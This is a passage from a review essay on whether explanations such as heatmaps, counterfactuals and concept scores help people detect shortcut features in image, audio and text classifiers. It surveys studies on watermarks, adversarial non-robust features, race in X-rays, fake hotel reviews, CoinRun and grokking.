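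The researchers knew what the model relied on because they could change one feature at a time and see whether its answer changed. Changing the legs reversed the answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. The background reversals went in no consistent direction.

The main study had 240 participants, and 192 gave usable answers. Each saw one of three displays:

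- a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by how sure the model was of its answer
- counterfactuals, which showed an animal gradually changing as the model's answer moved from one class to the other
- concepts that software had discovered automatically, with the relevant parts of example pictures highlighted

Participants then said whether each of five features was relevant to the model. The table gives the percentage who were right:

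| Feature | Used by the model? | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| **Overall** | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Participants did about as well overall with the grid, which doesn't explain the model's inner workings, as they did with the counterfactuals. They did much worse than guessing when they used the concepts. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlights usually covered the whole animal and didn't distinguish its colour from its shape.

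The overall scores hide the most useful result for detecting shortcuts, which is that counterfactuals raised the share of people who noticed the subtle colour bias from 59% to 82%. They also led more people to wrongly blame the background, because it changed very slightly along with the animal. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing this change, 12 thought it was relevant. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons of individual features in advance, so they are less secure than the overall result.

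Many people who missed the relevance of colour had noticed the colour itself. They wrongly assumed that a relevant feature had to hold in every picture, so they ruled colour out after seeing a few blue Stretchies. People who thought in terms of likelihood did better. The same mistake could easily affect checks on real models, since most shortcuts have exceptions. For instance, the hypothetical tag at hospital A was missing from 10% of the diseased X-rays.

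Sixt and colleagues also named all five features for the participants and asked about each in turn, which is help that the engineer with the knee model lacks. Even so, about four in ten of those with the grid failed to recognise that colour mattered. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism about artefacts that nobody has listed, but it also suggests that suspecting a feature is not always enough to recognise that it matters.

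### Simple and complicated cases

An earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), tested heatmaps, which the study above did not include. In the experiment, 64 people with a technical background studied twelve photographs and a network's answers for them, then predicted whether the network would detect the cat or horse in a similar new photograph. Participants who also saw heatmaps for the twelve photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not.

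The heatmaps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of the features named by people with heatmaps could be located on or near the animal, such as its legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps. Those without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that heatmaps might make people neglect properties that can't be highlighted. If so, heatmaps could make artefacts like blur harder to discover.

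The results are more favourable when the artefact is simple. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested with 1,150 participants whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new images. Heatmaps helped with a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, and with a classifier of leaves that most people can't tell apart. They didn't help people understand the mistakes of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Only the wolf and husky classifier had a planted bias, so the ImageNet result is evidence that heatmaps are a poor guide to complicated behaviour, but not evidence that they conceal shortcuts.

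*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) concludes from this work that heatmaps are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not what about that part mattered. When snow fills the highlighted region, the feature is fairly clear, but when the heatmap marks an animal's body, the feature could be its colour, shape or texture.

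### Conspicuous marks

Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often marked a tag that the model ignored, although their similarity index made this result hard to interpret. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem more directly. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no photographs in the third.

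Networks trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on photographs watermarked in the same way, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the evenly watermarked photographs had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets.

The researchers then made heatmaps with five methods and divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 for every kind of network when a photograph had the watermark, and about 1 when it didn't. If heatmaps reflect what a model has learned, the ratio should have been higher for the networks that used the watermark to tell dogs from cats than for the others. Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed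 in training explained 2 to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the model. They also depended on how brightness was encoded. Images normally use high numbers for bright pixels, and the watermark made pixels brighter. The researchers reversed this encoding, so that bright pixels had low numbers, and retrained the networks. The images contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

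This is a serious problem even for Adebayo and colleagues' more modest claim that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact. A person who suspects a watermark and finds it highlighted has mostly learned that the watermark stands out visually. A heatmap may still usefully draw attention to a mark that nobody had considered, but an edge filter may do the same.

Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and used each method's default settings. They also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, a distinction that might have separated the networks better. A network trained on evenly distributed watermarks might also need to process them to recognize the animal underneath. The ratio was consistently a little higher for networks that had learned the shortcut. That difference might show up in an average over thousands of pictures, but someone looking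 at a few heatmaps would not notice it.

Clark and colleagues think earlier successes need re-examination, including the copyright tag on the horse photographs, since that tag was also conspicuous. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag in and out of pictures and confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it, but it is less clear that the heatmap was responsible for the discovery. However, the neural network's heatmap for the horse photograph marked the horse and not the tag, which is hard to explain if heatmaps mark whatever stands out. The two classifiers were very different, so this comparison doesn't outweigh the watermark experiment, but it suggests that salience only partly explains what heatmaps mark.

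### Artefacts that nobody would have listed

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model relies on an artefact that nobody would have listed in advance. If this is rare, developers can list the likely artefacts and test for each one, and they hardly need explanations to discover them. If it is common, checklists will miss many artefacts, and heatmaps and concept scores have so far been unreliable at finding the ones they miss.

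Known cases don't settle whether explanations only confirm existing suspicions. Most researchers today would suspect hospital tags, chest drains and snowy backgrounds, partly because earlier models relied on them. They probably wouldn't think of the strips of sky that researchers had accidentally added to the edges of aeroplane photographs. But researchers can publish only the shortcuts they have found, which are likely to be the ones that are easier to find. People also tend to feel, once they know about a shortcut, that they would have guessed it.

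Some recent methods look for artefacts without starting from a list of suspected ones. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that an image model uses to recognise a class even though they rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. In a model trained on ImageNet, the search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both. This suggests the method is accurate but doesn't show that it can discover anything new.

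Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, came closer to the experiment needed. They trained sound classifiers on recordings they had selected to control whether spurious correlations were present. Their system extracted the moments of sound that explained the classifiers' decisions, had several audio models describe them in words, and used a language model to pick out recurring themes for people to review. Without being told what to look for, the system reliably uncovered shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. But a faint hum or a change in file compression might be much harder to describe than laughter, which is easy to recognise and has a common name.

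To measure how often artefacts are missing from people's lists, researchers would have to collect the lists before anyone trains a model. For perhaps fifty real datasets, subject specialists and people who know how the data were collected would list every artefact they could think of. Other researchers would then train models and test them on edited images and data from new sources to establish which shortcuts they had learned. Let *u* be the share of these shortcuts that appear on no list. New reviewers who had not seen the lists would search for shortcuts using either explanations or a plain grid of sorted pictures. If explanations reveal a further share *d* of the unlisted shortcuts beyond what the grid reveals, they expose an additional *u* × *d* of all the shortcuts. With *u* = 20% and *d* = 25%, this is 5%.

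The hardest part would be counting the shortcuts that nobody found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and their method could help here. If two teams search the same models independently and find *m* and *n* shortcuts, with *k* in common, the estimated total is

*m* × *n* / *k*

Suppose one team finds 12 shortcuts, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The estimated total is 15, and the teams have found 14 between them, so about one is still missing. The estimate would be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same subtle artefacts, which seems likely. The researchers could check by secretly planting some subtle artefacts, such as a slight blur, and counting how many both teams miss.

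## The case that a real feature need not make sense to people

On a fourth view, unlike those described so far, the fact that a feature makes no sense to people often doesn't make it suspect. There is little reason to expect people to be able to see or name the patterns that best predict a disease or the shape of a protein. Someone who rejects every strange feature therefore throws away real information and limits the model to what people already know.

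Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this view to Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue". The philosopher W. V. Quine had answered Goodman that people find green things alike because noticing such similarities helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but doesn't show that other features are useless for prediction. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to people.

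Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shape a protein folds into, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered the field's main competition. Later research suggested that networks may predict these shapes by detecting complex patterns across the whole chain of amino acids. Buckner speculates that people may be unable to grasp these patterns. If so, a biologist who insisted on features people can understand would have to accept worse predictions.

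### Relabelled photographs

The best-known experimental support comes from research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In one case, an invisible change made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the networks were responding to real patterns that people can't see. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as glitches.

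Their definitions are for a task with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any number that can be computed from an image *x*. It is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the right answer:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

It is also *robust* if this remains true after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) > 0

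A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Suppose the shape of the ears contributes 1 towards the right class, a faint texture contributes 0.1, and an opponent can shift either by 0.3. After the worst shift, the ears contribute 0.7, but the texture contributes −0.2, which favours the wrong class. The texture helps on unaltered images, so ordinary training does not discourage a network from using it.

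To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs, the researchers proceeded in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked another label at random, such as "cat". They then altered the pixels very slightly so that the network would classify the photograph as a cat.
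3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although anyone looking at it would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on nothing but these apparently mislabelled photographs.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

If the alterations had only exploited glitches in the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real cats and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3%. The researchers repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet:

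| Training photographs | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. With random labels, an alteration might add a little of a cat's appearance to the dog, and a later analysis found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule might label every dog "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns that people don't see but that real cats share with the altered dogs.

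This is good evidence that a feature can be invisible to people and still predict the answer on new photographs. But those photographs came from the same collections as the training data, and a spurious feature like the hospital tag would also predict the answer on new images from the same collection. So the experiment can't show whether the feature is a faint property of cats or of how someone collected or processed pictures of them.

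Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Methods that make explanations tidier would only hide some of the features the model uses. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to check models by interpreting them.

Later researchers have questioned how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) suggests a harder test. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial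 bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs, so their existence limits the theory without refuting it.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner accepts that these patterns aren't random noise, but denies that they must therefore be real properties of the objects. They could be artefacts, by which Buckner means something the processing itself contributes, rather than something in the picture, such as a tag or a stripe, as the word usually meant in earlier sections. A lens flare, for example, shows where the sun is, but its shape comes largely from the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. Buckner had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the jagged pattern they produced perfectly predicted being in that forest, even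 though it was not part of the forest.

A mathematical example shows how an artefact can be informative and misleading at once. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum is

(4/π) (sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + (sin 5*x*)/5 + …)

Near each jump, the sum overshoots. Adding more terms moves the peak closer to the jump, but its height settles at about 1.18 instead of 1, an effect called the *Gibbs phenomenon*. The peak reliably shows where the signal jumps but overstates the signal's height by about 18%.

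According to Buckner, whether scientists should use a feature they can't understand depends on what the feature is and what they want it for. Buckner suggests three ways to investigate. One is to look for the cause in the network's design. For example, researchers traced the checkerboard patterns in early image generators' pictures to the way the networks enlarged images. Another is to analyse the same data by very different methods and see whether the feature keeps appearing. The third is to intervene. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by changing one of the patterns a network had found, the pattern would be unlikely to be a mere artefact.

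Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence of the second kind. They trained five other types of network on photographs altered to fool one network. The types that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, which suggests that they pick up similar features. But all of these were image networks, so they could easily share an artefact. As Buckner says, researchers who don't know which design choices produce a feature won't know what to vary.

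### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found strange features in photographs that nobody had altered. They say that a model *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to a person. For an image *x* that the model assigns to class *c*, they looked for a minimal set of pixels *S* with

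*f*_c(*x*_S) ≥ τ

Here *f*_c is the model's confidence in the class, *x*_S is the image with every pixel outside *S* masked, and τ is a threshold such as 99%. The procedure removes pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the confidence least. On CIFAR-10, the remaining sets averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

The researchers then kept only the most important 5% of pixels in every training and test photograph and trained new networks on what was left. For one common type of network, the results were:

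| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 92.5% |
| Full photographs | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people tried to classify 100 photographs from the selected pixels and were right 19.2% of the time on average. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a network to classify an image were often outside the object. A network could recognise a pizza from the plate and the table, and a traffic light from the sky.

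Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the dataset. The 92.5% in the third row probably overstates how much information those pixels carry. A trained network had seen each whole photograph, including the test photographs, and chosen the pixels that best supported its own answer, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal that answer. The random pixels are a fairer test because no network chose them. They gave 50.3%, far better than guessing, so scattered pixels do carry real information, but not nearly as much as the selected ones seem to.

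Such patterns can be harmful even when a model's test score is high, because relying on them is overfitting in the wide sense, which held-out photographs don't reveal. Carter and colleagues compare overinterpretation to a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists had included in photographs when they already suspected cancer. Because it relied on the rulers, the model did well in testing but was useless for finding cancers nobody had suspected.

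They also found signs that overinterpretation causes mistakes. Networks typically needed fewer pixels to reach a given level of confidence on photographs they misclassified than on those they classified correctly. In another experiment, they randomly deleted a fifth of the pixels from each photograph in training and testing, which should disrupt patterns that depend on a few pixels. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary photographs but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. This fits their account, though training on damaged pictures might improve accuracy on other kinds of damage anyway.

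### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98.

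The researchers, who included radiologists, then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels with 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density, the networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as good as the whole. Networks even did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the radiologists couldn't tell what kind of image they were looking at. Training on data with an equal distribution of diseases did lower the AUC to 0.75, but no single cue explained the result.

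Other studies suggest that some of the signal may be quite ordinary. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite later findings that the patient's position during the X-ray contributes a lot, and that a simple count of an X-ray's grey levels can predict race to some extent. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports less accurate predictions that transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known differences between the groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks for heart MRI focused mostly outside the heart, on fat under the skin and flaws in the image. So a feature that experts can't find isn't necessarily a deep fact about the body.

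Whether the feature is legitimate depends on the task. The important case is a model that uses race to diagnose disease, since nobody needs a machine to guess a patient's race. Such a model might pass the generalisability standard at hospitals where a disease is more common in one group than in another. It would fail the human-likeness standard because no radiologist can see the cue, but that is a weak objection, since the feature would be no more acceptable if radiologists could see it.

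The stronger objection is harm to patients. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if they were Black or female. They also treat race as a social category, not a biological one, so race is hard to defend as a sign of disease under the relevance standard.

It is less clear that diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments only tested whether networks could predict race, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities. Sutariya and Petersen stress that a model can encode race without relying on it. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and tried to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.64 on held-out X-rays, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race, though the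 two studies differ in other ways.

Cropping the X-rays to the lungs had a modest benefit at best. On X-rays from another hospital system, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis (0.742 before and 0.738 after). The average difference in diagnostic accuracy between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. On X-rays from the original source, cropping reduced neither the encoding of race nor the difference between groups.

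There is also evidence on the other side, from a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper with lead authors Yuzhe Yang and Haoran Zhang. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes the paper. According to the version of that announcement on Everyday AI, the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest "fairness gaps". We would expect this correlation across models if they used race as a shortcut, but it could have other causes.

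### "Chicago" in hotel reviews

Some features puzzle people even though they are easy to read. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, studied models that detect fake hotel reviews. The dataset had 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones, which paid workers wrote by imagining a stay. A simple classifier that gave each word a weight was right 86.3% of the time, and it treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake.

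Lai and colleagues explain that people who are imagining a hotel stay tend to name the city, whereas people who were there name specific places. The word "Chicago" can therefore help a model identify fake reviews of Chicago hotels. To a reader who sees only the highlighted word, this looks like a mistake, because a real guest might well mention Chicago, so a lay check would probably have removed a useful feature. People also do poorly at the task itself. Participants reached only about 60% accuracy after a short tutorial on the patterns the model used, and somewhat over 70% when they also had the model's help on each review.

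Lai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task, which helps in judging how worrying an unfamiliar feature is. In *emulating* tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs, people supply the labels and are the standard of correctness. In *discovering* tasks, the labels come from events, such as whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel, and a model may find patterns that people have missed. If a network recognises a pizza by pixels that mean nothing to anyone, it is probably not doing what people do. That objection is much weaker for a detector of fake reviews, because people are not good at detecting them.

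"Chicago" still isn't clearly legitimate. It passes the relevance standard if Lai and colleagues are right about why it works, but fails the human-likeness standard because readers wouldn't use it. Whether it generalises depends on how we describe it. The word itself would be useless for hotels in Boston, but "names the city instead of a particular place" might work there. Even that could fail against professional fraudsters, who may know the hotel and have more reason to be convincing than workers paid to imagine a visit. The harm standard also counts against it, because a website that deleted reviews because of this word would silence some honest guests.

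### Readable features in a video game

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found evidence that a network's readability is related to how well it handles new situations. There would be no such relationship if strange features were as reliable as familiar ones. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The network also estimates its chance of finishing the level, and the researchers identified eight features in one of its layers that raised or lowered this estimate.

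Their *diversity hypothesis* is that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data are varied enough. A network trained on few game levels can memorise them without learning general features such as "saw" or "coin". With many levels, memorising stops working and the network has to recognise the objects. The hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns, and the researchers could read the features for objects but not most of the simpler visual features they are built from.

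To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two networks for each number. They measured generalisation by the share of unseen levels that a network completed. For readability, two researchers independently scored the eight features without being told the number of levels. They asked whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects, and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table averages their published figures:

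| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable (lowest and highest score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 100% | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 100% | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 100% | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 100% | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

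The readability of a network's features gave a hint of whether it had memorised the training levels. Success on those levels did not, because it hardly varied between networks. But readability was only loosely related to performance among the best networks, where success on unseen levels rose from 63% to 74% without the features becoming more readable. The judges also disagreed a good deal. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge called 53% of the features readable and the other 9%.

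Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and that they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call their hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges also marked a feature down if it relied on background objects, because they knew that these don't matter in the game. This is a problem for using readability as a sign of generalisation, because the scores partly measure whether the features were legitimate, and not just whether a person could read them.

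The researchers also tested whether the network used the features they had named. They edited it to ignore the "saw" feature, and the share of levels it failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This edit is much better evidence than a heatmap. However, when they left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, it hit a saw in 32.2% of levels. The network must have had other ways to detect saws that the readable feature didn't capture, and they presumably helped it on unseen levels too.

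A readable feature can also generalise to new levels for the wrong reason. CoinRun always puts the coin at the end of the level, so a network can succeed by heading there. When other researchers trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin, the agents ran past it. Training on thousands of varied levels hadn't prevented this, because the coin's position never varied.

### Recognising a general method of addition

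We would most expect a network's features to make sense to people when the task is one they understand completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 numbers instead of 12, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. A network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it could either memorise those answers or learn a method that works for every pair.

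At first such networks memorise. They get the training pairs right and fail on the rest, and only much later, after a long period without apparent progress, do they begin to answer unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was computing by the end. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means combining two rotations. For a rotation speed ω = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, it uses the school identities

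cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) − sin(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

sin(ω(*a* + *b*)) = sin(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*) + cos(ω*a*) sin(ω*b*)

It then scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

which is highest when *c* is correct. For 100 + 50, the combined rotation with *k* = 1 is one full turn and 37/113 of another, so it ends in the same place as the rotation for 37. The network adds up the scores from several values of *k*, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly.

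An observer who knows trigonometry can see that this method, unlike a table of memorised answers, must work for pairs the network was not trained on. The two-step check of an explanation is at its strongest here, because the observer's background knowledge amounts to a proof.

The same knowledge let the researchers measure the two methods separately during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when they keep only the part of its output that comes from the important rotation speeds. *Excluded loss* is its error on the training pairs when they remove that part. Removing the rotations barely raises this error if the network has only memorised the pairs, but raises it more once the network depends on the rotations.

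Using these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorises answers, then gradually builds the trigonometric method, and finally removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising this work, explains that the general method is in place before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. The jump is delayed because the memorised answers interfere with the method until the last phase. For part of training, someone who could interpret the network's internals would therefore know more about how it would later perform than someone who looked only at its accuracy on unseen pairs. But the researchers could track the method's growth only because they had already found it in the finished network.

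*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) separates the general method from memorisation in a similar way. It isolates the trigonometric part of the network's output, on the hypothesis that only these two methods matter much for the network's error. That assumption is reasonable for modular addition but would be hard to defend for a network that reads X-rays, because such a network might combine dozens of real signs and shortcuts. Radiologists also have no theorem from which to derive which patterns in a lung must indicate pneumonia.

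Even for a task as simple as addition, a general method need not be one that people expect. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later research in which networks learned either the "Clock" method, which resembles how people read a clock, or an unfamiliar one called "Pizza", which researchers could still work out. Someone who accepted only the familiar method would have rejected the networks that used Pizza, even though they could add.

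## Experts and laypeople compared

If background knowledge helps people detect spurious features, those who know more about a subject should be better at finding them. A direct test would show experts and laypeople the same explanations of the same flawed models and ask both groups what the models had learned, but nobody appears to have run one. Dermatologists used altered photographs to audit skin-cancer classifiers, but no laypeople reviewed the same images. Crowd workers removed words from the newsgroup classifier, but no scholars of religion repeated the task.

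Researchers have more often measured outcomes other than detection. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Of these, 31 measured trust and 15 measured the detection of undesired behaviour, such as a model's use of a feature it should ignore. The studies that bear on expertise mostly look at trust or at the decisions people make with a model's help, both of which differ from detection.

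### Trust in invented explanations

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked whether experts and laypeople trust models for different reasons. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, who imagined advising an organisation on which image classifiers to recommend. There were three tasks:

- telling male monarch butterflies from females, which the researchers taught to the students but not the doctors
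- telling monarchs from viceroys, another butterfly, which they taught to both groups
- telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on X-rays, which they taught to neither, because the doctors already knew how

The students were therefore the experts in the first task and the laypeople in the third, and the doctors were the reverse. The researchers counted people as experts only if they classified all four of a task's images correctly on their own.

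Each image supposedly came with a different model, always with an accuracy of 97%. The researchers invented the explanations to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. Each heatmap marked either the right part of the image or an irrelevant part, and had either a very high faithfulness score (such as 0.95) or a very low one (such as 0.05). The researchers told participants how to interpret this score, which measures how often a simple stand-in for the model gives much the same output as the model on slightly altered inputs. Each task had four images, one for each combination of heatmap type and high or low score. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

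The table shows how much the average rating rose when the heatmap became plausible or the score became high, with the other held constant. Asterisks mark the differences the paper treats as statistically significant.

| Task and group | Effect of plausibility, high score | Effect of plausibility, low score | Effect of high score, plausible heatmap | Effect of high score, implausible heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
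| Butterfly sex, doctors (lay) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Butterfly sex, students (expert) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, students (lay) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, doctors (expert) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

People clearly went by plausibility when they knew the subject. Both groups did so when telling monarchs from viceroys, which makes eight significant results out of eight. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats", where "F value" meant the faithfulness score. The effect doesn't seem to require years of training, since students who had just learned what to look for on a butterfly's wing behaved much like doctors looking at lungs.

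The evidence for the paper's other claim, that laypeople go by faithfulness, is much weaker. Only one of the four tests was significant, and neither X-ray test was. One student relied on the faithfulness score for the X-rays because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", but the students' average ratings barely changed with the score. The doctors' ratings of plausible heatmaps changed more (0.82 against 0.32), though that result wasn't significant either.

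The paper also misstates its significance threshold. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36 to reduce the risk of chance findings. They give the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. The asterisks marking significant results fit the correct figure. The one significant result for laypeople has a p-value of 0.00077, so it would fail at 0.0001, as would three of the eight for experts. The doctors' X-ray results may contain another error. Their two test statistics for plausibility (5.78 and 4.5) are the same as one group's for monarchs and viceroys, even though the average differences don't match.

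In the study by Han and colleagues, the experts (doctors) were much better than the laypeople (students) at the judgement that matters most for catching a shortcut. When a faithful heatmap marks an irrelevant part of the lung, the model is using the wrong feature and should be rejected. The doctors lowered their ratings by 1.81 points in that case, and the students by 0.23. The doctors' mistake was to rate a model 1.11 points higher for a plausible heatmap even when the score indicated that the heatmap was unfaithful and therefore meant very little. Han and colleagues give the laypeople too much credit when they conclude that laypeople "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness" while experts are subject to a bias.

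In practice, people rarely have a trustworthy faithfulness score. Without one, laypeople lack the only clue they could have used here, and experts can keep making the same mistake without warning.

Other studies of trust report more mixed results. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) cites an experiment in which explanations raised trust among experts but not non-experts, while Han and colleagues cite several papers in which domain knowledge tended to lower trust. Both findings could be true if experts start out more sceptical.

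Experts also differ among themselves. Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, showed forecasts of food prices to four people who worked in food and agriculture and had experience with such models. Two trusted the model throughout and two did not. The most prominent influence on their trust was whether a forecast matched their expectations, but their expectations differed. One distrusted the first forecast because the curve rose more steeply than he expected, and another trusted it because prices usually rise. Four people are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but whether an expert finds a model's output plausible may depend a good deal on the expert.

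### Diagnosis with a biased model

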